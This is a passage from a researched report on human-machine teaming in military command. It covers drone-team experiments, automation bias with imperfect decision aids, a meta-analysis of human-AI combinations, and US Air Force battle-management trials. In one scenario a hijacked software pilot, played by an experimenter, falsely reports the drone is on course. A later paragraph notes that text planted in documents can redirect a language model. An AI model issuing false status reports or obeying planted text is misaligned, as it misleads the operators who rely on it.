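The expert pilot, by contrast, asked for each piece of information when it was needed, which got the navigator and photographer to send more without being asked. The researchers call this spread of one member's habits to the others entrainment. Only the teams with the expert improved their mission scores over the day. Their odds of dealing with a surprise, such as a new target appearing mid-mission, were also about four times those of the novice teams and seven times those of the software teams. The experiment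 can't show how much of the improvement came from entrainment, because the expert was also a better pilot, but one member's timing can evidently help or hurt the other two.

Some of the effect could come from what people expect of a machine. Cooke and colleagues tested this with 20 teams whose pilots were all human, telling the navigator and photographer in half of them that the pilot was a program. The two groups performed almost identically. Those told the pilot was a program liked their pilot more and reported a lower workload by the last mission. They also gave more suggestions, 696 against 511, which the researchers interpreted as a need to control the machine, though the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When asked afterwards, 90% of this group said they had suspected the pilot was a person. The researchers attribute this to the question's leading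 wording, but the deception may not have worked well.

### Broken displays, a faulty pilot and a hijacking

The next experiments tested how such teams recover when something breaks. It is hard to make a real program fail on schedule, so a trained experimenter in another room played the software pilot and told nobody. According to *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, this pilot used a restricted vocabulary to sound like a computer. The failures were of three kinds:

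- Automation failures: a display went blank, so that the photographer, for example, could no longer see the distance to the target and had to get it from a teammate.
- Autonomy failures: the pilot itself misbehaved, by asking again and again for information it already had, applying the wrong altitude, or leaving a target before the photographer had taken the picture.
- Cyberattack: a supposed hijacker flew the drone towards an enemy waypoint while the pilot's messages reported that it was on course. Someone had to notice and alert an intelligence officer.

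Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, analysed two of these experiments, one with 22 teams and one with 30. They wanted to measure how quickly a team changes its way of working when something goes wrong. Every second, their software recorded who was sending or reading a message, which controls people were using and what the drone was doing, and combined these into a single state of the system. They then calculated the variety of states in each two-minute window as entropy:

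H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the window that the system spends in state i. A system that stays in one state for the whole two minutes has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that splits its time equally among four states has 2 bits. The measure reflects the same idea as Ashby's law of requisite variety, which the researchers cite. They expected a team to need more variety when a failure placed greater demands on it, and better teams to reach that variety sooner.

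Variety rose during failures. In the first experiment it was highest when the software pilot malfunctioned, lower when a display failed, and lowest in routine flying. But strong and weak teams showed about the same amount. During autonomy failures, teams whose drone changed its pattern of flight sooner processed targets more efficiently. The correlation between time to change and efficiency was about −0.33, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the differences in efficiency. The two measures also overlap, since a team that gets its picture of a target quickly can change course sooner.

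The second experiment added more complicated failures, and some of the correlations were stronger. In one failure, the pilot lost its altitude and speed readings and also left the target too early. Teams that changed their pattern of messages sooner handled this failure better, with a correlation of −0.52. Early reorganisation was also associated with recovery from the cyberattack and from a progressive loss of power to the screens. It made no detectable difference when the photographer's link to the pilot failed, and for the simpler autonomy failures its correlation with the mission score had the opposite sign.

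These results are suggestive at best. In the first experiment alone, Grimm and colleagues examined 192 correlations, of which nine or ten would pass the usual significance test by chance. They therefore concentrated on the larger ones, and a few are too strong to dismiss as luck. They also counted several failures from the same team as separate cases, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A correlation also can't show whether reorganising quickly helps a team recover or whether more capable teams are better at both.

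In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) found that low-performing teams trusted the supposed software pilot less than other teams did. Distrust may have led people to stop working with the pilot, or they may have lost trust in it because the mission was going badly.

### Training the people

Random assignment gives better evidence about causes. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, assigned 30 teams at random to three kinds of training, again with an experimenter playing the software. (This is a different Johnson from the one who wrote *Coactive Design*, and the teams are the ones in Grimm and colleagues' second experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.)

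The researchers designed two courses based on an earlier comparison of the three best and three worst teams. One taught teams to share information promptly, which display failures seemed to require. The other taught persistence, meaning repeating an instruction until the pilot got it right, which pilot failures seemed to require.

In coordination training, people learned what information their teammates had. During a single practice mission, the software pilot also requested missing information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. In calibration training, people learned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and during practice it responded late, so they had to resend a message. The remaining ten teams had ordinary training. All the teams then flew five missions.

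Teams given coordination training overcame more failures of the pilot and processed targets faster than teams with ordinary training, but they coped no better than the other teams with broken displays. This was not the pattern of benefits the researchers had predicted. The coordination-trained teams also had the highest ratio of information volunteered to information requested of the three groups. The training combined instruction with the pilot's example, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. It took only a few slides and one 40-minute mission, and its effects lasted for the rest of the day.

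Compared with ordinary training, calibration training preserved trust but did not improve performance. After five missions, people who had been warned about the pilot's faults agreed more strongly than the others that they had trusted it. On a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill, the groups did not differ significantly. Johnson and colleagues interpret the first result as better calibration, but a question about trust in general can't show whether people relied on the pilot at the right moments. By the last mission, these teams had seen the pilot misread instructions and get hijacked. The Patriot crews also trusted their software, so a commander might not want a warning that keeps trust high through repeated failures.

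### What language models change

Participants had to write to the 2016 program using a template, because it couldn't handle the range of things people naturally type. Newer software has largely removed this limitation. Current language models can read abbreviated, misspelled chat and ask about anything unclear. This saves people from learning set phrases, and it also lets them report things the template may have no phrase for, such as something odd that a photographer notices. A team most needs its members to talk in these unusual cases.

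Better language closes only part of the gap, however. The novice human pilots understood English, yet their teams scored 249 against the expert's 398, because they lacked the expert's flying skill and sense of when to speak. A language model normally produces text only when another program calls it, so whoever builds the teammate must decide which events should make it send an unrequested message. This is easy in the drone task, where the messages always come in the same order and a rule such as "if the altitude limit hasn't arrived within 20 seconds, ask for it" needs no language model. It is much harder in a headquarters, where hardly anyone has written down who needs to know what, as the Berkeley researchers found aboard aircraft carriers.

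Fluency also does nothing to prevent the two most worrying failures in these experiments. In the first, the software pilot goes silent, and the remedy is an independent signal that it has stopped working. In the second, a hijacked pilot reports that it is on course. A fluent, confident false report may be harder to doubt than one in stilted computer language. Language models have also given attackers a new way to take control, because text planted in a message or document can redirect the model.

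All of the drone studies described here used either the cognitive model or a person imitating such a program, so they can't show how much better a language model would do. A test would be simple to set up. Researchers could use a language model as the pilot, keep the same missions and scoring, and see whether its teams volunteer more information and whether the pilot still loses nearly 300 points when its teammates are people.

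### From students to a headquarters

The participants were mostly students at Arizona State University, who earned $10 an hour and received at most about an hour and a half of training. They worked in teams of three for one day, or two days in the longer experiment. No team member outranked another, and they lost points for mistakes.

Some of these differences probably make the software look better than it would in service. It matched novices, but in a headquarters it would be replacing trained officers. Trained officers working with it might also get more out of it, because they would already be in the habit of passing on information and less likely to pick up a passive pilot's habits. Naval experiments after the Vincennes found that coordination training also helped all-human teams under high stress, so there is some reason to expect the training result to hold when the stakes are higher.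 The effect of rank is harder to guess. A student risks nothing by telling the pilot that it is off course, but a junior officer may feel it is risky to contradict a system the general has just praised.

The difference in team size is more serious. Three people can learn one another's needs in an afternoon, and one member's timing directly affects both of the others. A staff of two hundred has thousands of possible pairs, so a program that volunteered information to everyone who might want it would overwhelm them. The experiments treat pushing more information as better, which is true when each person has two teammates and a dozen targets. In the queueing example, an aid that sent an officer too many items for review lost all its benefit.

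The failures were also more controlled than real ones. The researchers chose them in advance, and each had a known solution and lasted five to ten minutes. The only unplanned software failures these studies report occurred in four missions in which the real program went silent, and the researchers excluded those missions from the analysis.

This laboratory is typical. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey with co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, note that most of the 76 studies in O'Neill's review took place in laboratories and have limited application to the real world. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies from 2007 to 2024 and found that few examine how such teams form or how they improve over the long term. That gap matters because the mission scores of the teams with the synthetic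 pilot fell over five missions, and nobody knows whether they would have recovered with many more.

The largest gap in the case for teaming is that none of these experiments compares a software teammate with a good tool. They compare a software teammate with a human one, or one kind of training with another. In the drone task, the pilot spends much of its effort passing on limits that the navigator already has and agreeing on settings that the photographer already knows. An ordinary autopilot could accept both directly and warn when they conflict, and the team would need far fewer messages. Such a team might beat the expert's 398, but it might also fail the first time a display went blank.

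## Laboratory experiments on decision aids under time pressure

Experiments on decision aids study software used as a tool, a comparison missing from the drone studies. A decision aid sorts information or recommends a choice, but a person makes the decision, and the software has no role of its own on the team. Researchers can therefore give people the same task with no aid, a modest aid or an ambitious one, and can sometimes score the software working alone. They can also deliberately introduce errors into the aid's output to test whether it reduces workload but leads to worse decisions.

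### Matching weapons to targets

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) built a simulated command task, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe in some detail. Participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, picked the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to attack it. They worked with one of four kinds of aid:

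- Information: a list of possible pairings, with facts such as the distance between the units, but no ranking.
- Low decision support: all the pairings, ranked from best to worst.
- Medium decision support: the three best pairings.
- High decision support: the single best pairing.

The researchers set the decision aids to be right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the advice was right, people chose more accurately, especially with the decision aids, and most of all with the one that offered a single choice. Right advice from a decision aid also made them faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three decision aids, even the one that only ranked the full list, but did not fall with the information aid.

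Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to what is left for the person to do. Someone given a plain list still has to weigh the options and sees the facts while doing so. When the aid ranks the options, it has already weighed them, and people may stop looking for options it doesn't favour. Crocoll and Coury found much the same in 1990 with an air-defence task, in which imperfect software did more harm when it recommended an identification than when it only gave information about the target.

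Wrong advice also did more damage when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, perhaps because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

Whether a staff should want the recommendation therefore depends on how often it is right. If an aid is right with probability r, and people decide correctly with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is

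ra + (1 − r)b

In the invented figures below, people without any aid are right 85% of the time.

| | Accuracy when aid is right | Accuracy when aid is wrong | Overall, if aid is right 80% of the time | Overall, if aid is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information aid | 92% | 85% | 91% | 92% |
| Decision aid | 97% | 40% | 86% | 94% |

At 80% reliability, the decision aid is hardly better than no aid. It outperforms the information aid once it is right more than 90% of the time, and at 95% reliability it still does so even if people have come to trust it so much that they decide correctly in only 20% of the cases where its advice is wrong. A staff that cares about its average accuracy could reasonably prefer the decision aid. But in 1,000 decisions with the 95% aid, about half of the 60 or so errors come from the 50 cases in which the aid was wrong, and an enemy who learns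 what those cases look like can produce more of them.

Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of imperfect automation. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) tested air traffic controllers, who detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand. Their performance dropped significantly with an imperfect aid, and they showed a slight tendency to do worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms.

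### Degree of automation

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, including the weapon-matching task, to examine how outcomes change as the degree of automation rises. Software has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given job or takes over later stages of the work. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions of the aid from least to most automated, then calculated how consistently each outcome rose or fell along that ranking, on a scale from −1 to +1.

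| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it stops and they have to do the job by hand. The evidence that it reduces workload is weaker than its promoters usually claim. In six of the twelve experiments, people reported less workload with more automation, in four there was no relation, and in two they reported more. The correlations show how regularly gains and losses occur but not how large they are, so they can't be used to weigh one against the other and find the best degree of automation.

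The analysts separately examined six experiments that compared software for analysing information with software that chose an action. In these experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions if a failure would be serious. This advice fits the weapon-matching results, but the evidence for it is weaker than the −0.90 correlation suggests, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

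Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of studies reasonable but doubt that such results predict much about complex workplaces. Like Perrow, they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They would start from observations in real work settings and build general principles from them. Their objection is more persuasive for a headquarters, where several people handle an aid's output before anyone acts on it, than for a single operator labelling tracks on one screen, which is close to what the experiments simulate.

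An aid that breaks down also differs from one that gives bad advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish wrong advice, which invites automation bias, from missing advice, which leaves people vulnerable if they have stopped watching for themselves. People would hardly overlook an aid that goes blank, but they may not notice when it fails to flag one aircraft.

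Some designs do lower workload without an obvious loss. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), one person supervised a drone and a ground robot through missions of about five minutes. The participant had six seconds to identify each target before it disappeared, and had to reroute the robot around obstacles, answer radio calls and notice when a unit's symbol moved on the map. In an earlier study by Durlach, people noticed 79% of such movements on a command map, but only 37% when something else on the screen changed at the same moment.

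Participants worked by hand, with software that always recognised the drone's targets for them, or with software that did so only when they had begun to miss movements on the map. Both kinds of help lowered workload and improved situation awareness, but participants with the occasional help had the lowest workload and noticed more of the movements than those with constant help. This is good evidence for moving work away from an overloaded team member. However, the researchers could tell who was overloaded only because they had planted the movements and knew the right answers. A headquarters would need another sign of overload, such as the number of tracks waiting.

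Lower workload can also mean that people have stopped thinking about the task. In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, Army participants received directions about targets from a person, a robot or a computer. Those directed by the computer reported a lower workload than those directed by a person, but they were also less accurate and had lower situation awareness. The least experienced participants ignored all directions and engaged targets as they saw fit.

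### Showing the reasons

If people follow bad advice because they can't see what is wrong with it, showing them the software's reasoning might help. Researchers call this transparency. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) tested it with operators who directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed three sets of eight missions, and the agent showed more information about its recommendations in some sets than in others. In three missions of each set, the first choice was wrong because of information the agent lacked, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

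Operators performed better as the agent revealed more. Their workload, whether self-reported or measured objectively, didn't rise, and they took no longer to respond. Earlier studies had found that transparency added to people's time and effort. These results don't show, however, that the explanations made the work any lighter.

The agent made the kind of errors that explanations expose well. An operator who knows that the commander wants to avoid a certain road, and sees that the agent used only distance and fuel, can immediately spot what was left out. Transparency therefore helps most when the operator has information that the software lacks, and does little against common-cause errors.

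Operators also trusted the agent more when it revealed more. More trust is not necessarily good when an agent is wrong in three out of eight missions, but the operators also performed better, which suggests that they became more selective about when to follow it.

Operators can perform worse when a decision aid gives them too much information. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army review, describes experiments in which an agent suggested route changes to a person who was supervising a convoy and watching for threats. Short written reasons made people less likely to accept bad suggestions, but superfluous information hurt their performance. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that telling operators how uncertain the agent was did not further increase their trust, and that transparency can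 help operators without increasing their workload. For a crew with four minutes to identify an aircraft, one line stating which flight plans the software has checked is probably more useful than a page on how it classified the aircraft.

### Together or apart

These experiments all test whether an aid improves a person's work. Comparing the person and software together with the software alone is a harder test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

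| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI helped people considerably, but on average an organisation would have done better using only the person or only the AI, whichever was stronger. The gain in creating content could be due to chance, but the difference between creating content and making decisions is too large for that. A small part of the average loss may be a statistical effect, because picking the higher of two imprecise scores tends to select one that is too high by chance.

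Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study in which three tasks used the same screens, the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. They report scores for two of the tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

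Simple arithmetic shows how demanding that judgement becomes. Suppose the AI is right with probability q. A person who reviews every answer spoils a share s of the right ones and corrects a share c of the wrong ones. The review improves on the AI alone only if

(1 − q)c > qs

Suppose a reviewer changes one in twenty of an AI's right answers to a wrong one. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the reviewer has to correct more than about 14% of its errors to improve the overall results. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the reviewer has to correct more than 95% of them. At 99%, the reviewer would make the results worse even by correcting every error. As the AI becomes more accurate, a person who decides every case is therefore more likely to do harm, unless they leave most answers alone and can tell which few to question.

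An update restricted to generative AI had similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find, read and code the studies, and by 26 October the agents had collected results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The shortfall looks bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had also scored the AI alone. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably older than those now in use.

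In the update, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports the first mechanism in the case for teaming, a division of tasks by strength. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to test this. The update also found that people gained more over working alone when the AI provided explanations, whereas in the 2024 analysis explanations made no significant difference. Generative models may give more useful explanations than earlier software did. But neither finding is based on randomly assigning teams to one arrangement or the other across all the studies, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

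When law or policy requires a person to decide, an aid should be judged by whether it improves that person's decisions, and it usually does. In tasks the software could handle alone, such as responding to a missile seconds away, the person has often performed worse than the software. But accuracy on a laboratory task does not measure accountability or the chance of a failure that the designers never foresaw, which are the main reasons for keeping a person involved.

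### Identifying aircraft in seven seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the air-defence crew's problem. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from features such as the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation, which was said to come from an AI or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

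Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, and slightly more often when the picture was harder. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with no background in AI switched 20% of the time, those with a little 25%, and those with the most 16%. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

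The pattern is plausible, but participants who changed their answers weren't necessarily showing automation bias. They averaged only 53% correct in the untimed practice rounds, where guessing would have given 50%, and someone who can barely do the task has good reason to take advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

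Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the first survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials (including those where the advice was right), and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences in practice scores and background.

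This is encouraging, since cadets will soon be the officers who use such aids. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in training. The public made no such distinction. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. But the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding only to a description of its reliability, which in service may come from the manufacturer.

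Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust a much bigger problem than undue trust. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include many trials in which participants had already answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it. The percentage is based on 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the AI would have given any advice, whether or not it contradicted the participant.

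Two features of the experiment may make automation bias look rarer than it would be in service. The AI's advice was no better than chance, whereas a fielded aid would be right far more often. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The weapon-matching task gave the same result. Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, and many people are reluctant to change an answer once they have given it.

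Both surveys presented prepared answers as if they came from an AI, so they show how people treat advice they believe comes from a machine. *AutoAnalysis* covers real generative models but does not discuss soldiers specifically. When an officer asks a language model why it chose a label, its answer may expose an error or make the error more persuasive. Finding out which happens more often would require an experiment in which serving officers use a current model under time pressure.

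### Time to check

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports an experiment in which people under time pressure were faster when the AI's advice came first than when it was presented in other ways, but they also over-relied on it more often. Without time pressure, the order of advice did not produce this trade-off. People who were generally prone to over-rely on the AI were also faster on average.

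When a display labels a track before an officer first looks at it, the officer sees the advice before making a judgment. The West Point cadets answered before they saw the AI's advice, so their results may have little relevance to a crew with such a display.

Decision aids save time partly because people read a short list instead of a long one, which doesn't reduce accuracy if the list is good. They may also save time because people don't check the aid's output. The aid in the queueing example doubled the number of tracks an officer could clear, but it would be far less valuable if the officer did this by approving labels unread. Few buyers would notice the difference in a demonstration where the software is always right.

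The results of these experiments differ largely because some participants could recognise bad advice in the time they had and others could not. Operators of the uncrewed vehicles could, because they knew the commander's intent and the agent lacked that information. People identifying birds could too, because they had better knowledge of birds than the AI. People judging hotel reviews had no such advantage, and more time might not have helped them. In the weapon-matching task, participants with the information aid had to compare the pairings themselves, while those given a ranking could skip the comparison and often did.

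Designers can choose when to show the software's advice to suit the decision. For a fixed target, an analyst can record a judgement before seeing the software's, which takes a few more minutes but keeps the two opinions more independent. For an aircraft four minutes away, the crew may need the software's label at once, with a short note of what the software has not checked. When a missile will arrive in forty seconds, forming a judgement before seeing the recommendation will probably take too long, but a person who sees it first will probably approve it.

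## Military field experiments: battle-management trials and the Scarlet Dragon exercises

Few participants in the laboratory experiments did the kind of work that decision aids would support in service. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested such aids with people who do that work, in two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most of the participants are battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. In a separate series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, an Army corps has developed targeting software and used it when firing live rounds. Both series have led to large claims about speed or staffing, and most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the events or from their partners.

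### The three trials of 2025

The Air Force team behind DASH divides command and control into 52 decisions, a scheme it calls the Transformational Model. Each trial in 2025 covered one of them. In an unclassified office in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and an Air Force team built software for that decision and revised it as battle managers tried it in simulated combat.

The first trial, in April, covered decisions about what to do with something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. According to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software, and their average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice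 as many problems as the people had on their own and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar level of error.

The second trial, in July, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. This can be slow because one strike may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), whose reporter watched part of the trial, describes 45-minute simulations of an air raid. The software responded to each order with a ranked list of available weapons, often with reasons, and a battle manager picked one. An airman said each order had taken his crew about ten minutes without the software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' programs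 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people.

In the third trial, in September, the software drew up whole courses of action, and British officers joined the Americans and Canadians. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a Navy ship that had broken down and was drifting (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). In the best-known result of the series, published by the Air Force on DVIDS, a Pentagon media service, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

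People made the final choice in all of this work. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the work is moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. By "on the loop" he means that the computer makes and prioritises all the recommendations and a person then makes some final decisions, which is more usually called "in the loop". This arrangement still changes what the human contributes. A battle manager who picks from a ranked list does the same job as the participants in the weapon-matching experiment, whose accuracy fell steeply when the ranking was wrong.

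### Chained tools and workload in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which linked the three decisions from 2025. One program recommended what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to that action, and a third added the supporting forces and the timing. Different companies wrote the programs, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the battle managers.

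There is little published evidence on MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain as saying that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could do five or six in that time with the tool. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that the first trends resembled the earlier results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

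Linking programs also lets a mistake in one step carry through to the next. If each step were right 97% of the time, mistakes were independent and nobody caught them, three steps would all be right 91% of the time. In the Air Force's scheme, generating a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out, and all 13 would be right only 67% of the time. People checking the work between steps could catch many of these mistakes, but checking would use up some of the time the software had saved.

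The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026, and specialists analysed data on the operators' workload (Henley, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, Air Combat Command, 2026). A Space Force member led the crew, and the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the crew were working. In the article, Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the research laboratory, said the data confirmed that battle managers in air and space face the same mental demands, and that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". The article gives no workload scores, so it is hard to tell whether the crew had more attention for difficult judgements or, like the Army participants who took directions from a computer, had a lighter load and a poorer grasp of the situation.

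### What the 97% and 48% compare

The 97% is the score of the best tool from seven teams, while the 48% is typical human performance. Picking the best of several scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, with an 80% chance of getting each one right, the luckiest would score about 90% on average. The gap between 97% and 48% is too wide for luck to explain, but the winning tool might well score lower next time. The fairest comparison would be between the best tool and the best human crew, or between the average tool and the average crew.

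The winning tool's one-minute planning time leaves out the work of its developers, who had standardised the data from the briefing, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form the program could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever orders or weapons changed.

Ohlund acknowledged to Breaking Defense that the people were at a disadvantage. He had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and put them under stress. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of how well various missiles and jammers worked, and often forgot or misremembered what they had read. Most knew air operations best, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures they normally used. The material was also new to the software, but the software could recall the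 tables accurately. The trial is good evidence that a program can help people with unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence about a headquarters where an officer who forgets how a jammer performs can ask a specialist.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, said that some of the plans software generated in the second trial weren't viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The simulation in the third trial couldn't fully include weather, so organisers manually announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could respond correctly to a closed airfield and still send an infrared weapon into cloud, so the 97% doesn't show that developers had fixed the fault Claude described.

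Claims about speed depend heavily on what the Air Force counts. Claude said that people in the second trial produced three courses of action in 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the software 120 times as fast per batch, or 400 times as fast per plan, which is the figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Ohlund put the speedup in the same trial at sixteenfold. All three figures describe how quickly software makes recommendations, which a crew still has to read.

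Reviewing the solutions could take far longer than generating them. 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. One company's software was right about 70% of the time, and at that rate about 1,800 of the 6,000 would be invalid. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review them all. The software ranks its solutions so that nobody has to do this. The accuracy of the top few on each list is therefore the most important figure, but the Air Force published overall accuracy instead.

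The sponsor also had an interest in the outcome. Ohlund's team wrote the Transformational Model, used the trials partly to test it, and announced the results. The team kept the companies anonymous, so no buyer or outside researcher can check their tools. But the organisers were open about the problems. Claude discussed the faulty plans a few days after an enthusiastic press release, and Ohlund said none of the tools in the third trial was ready for operational use.

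### Whether the team beats its parts

Frost told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". Testing this claim requires scoring people alone, software alone and the two together on the same problems. The published trial results include only some of these scores.

| Trial | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
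|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Baseline for speed and errors | Errors on a par with people's | Decided seven times as fast |
| July 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds, some not viable | Faster, according to participants |
| September 2025 | 48% of plans viable | 97% viable for the best tool | No accuracy figure |
| May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | No figure | Five or six tasks in the same time, according to one captain |

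The April result supports half of Frost's claim, since people with software decided faster than people without it. However, the crews did the unaided run first and may have improved with practice, although practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times as fast. Having half the crews start with the software would have settled the question with little extra effort.

No published result from these trials supports the other half of the claim, that the team also beats the software alone. The September result gives some reason to doubt it. If 97% of a tool's plans are viable, a reviewer who corrects every bad plan but replaces more than about 3% of the good ones with bad ones will still lower the share of viable plans. People whose own plans were viable 48% of the time might find that standard hard to meet. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis adds to the doubt, because it found that human-AI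 combinations usually did worse than the stronger partner alone.

A viable plan can still be the wrong one if it uses up missiles that the commander wants to keep for tomorrow or takes a risk that the target doesn't justify. A person might add most by choosing among ten viable plans, but the published scores don't measure that choice. Ohlund says future trials will present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would test joint decisions better but would be harder for judges to score.

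### The case for quick trials

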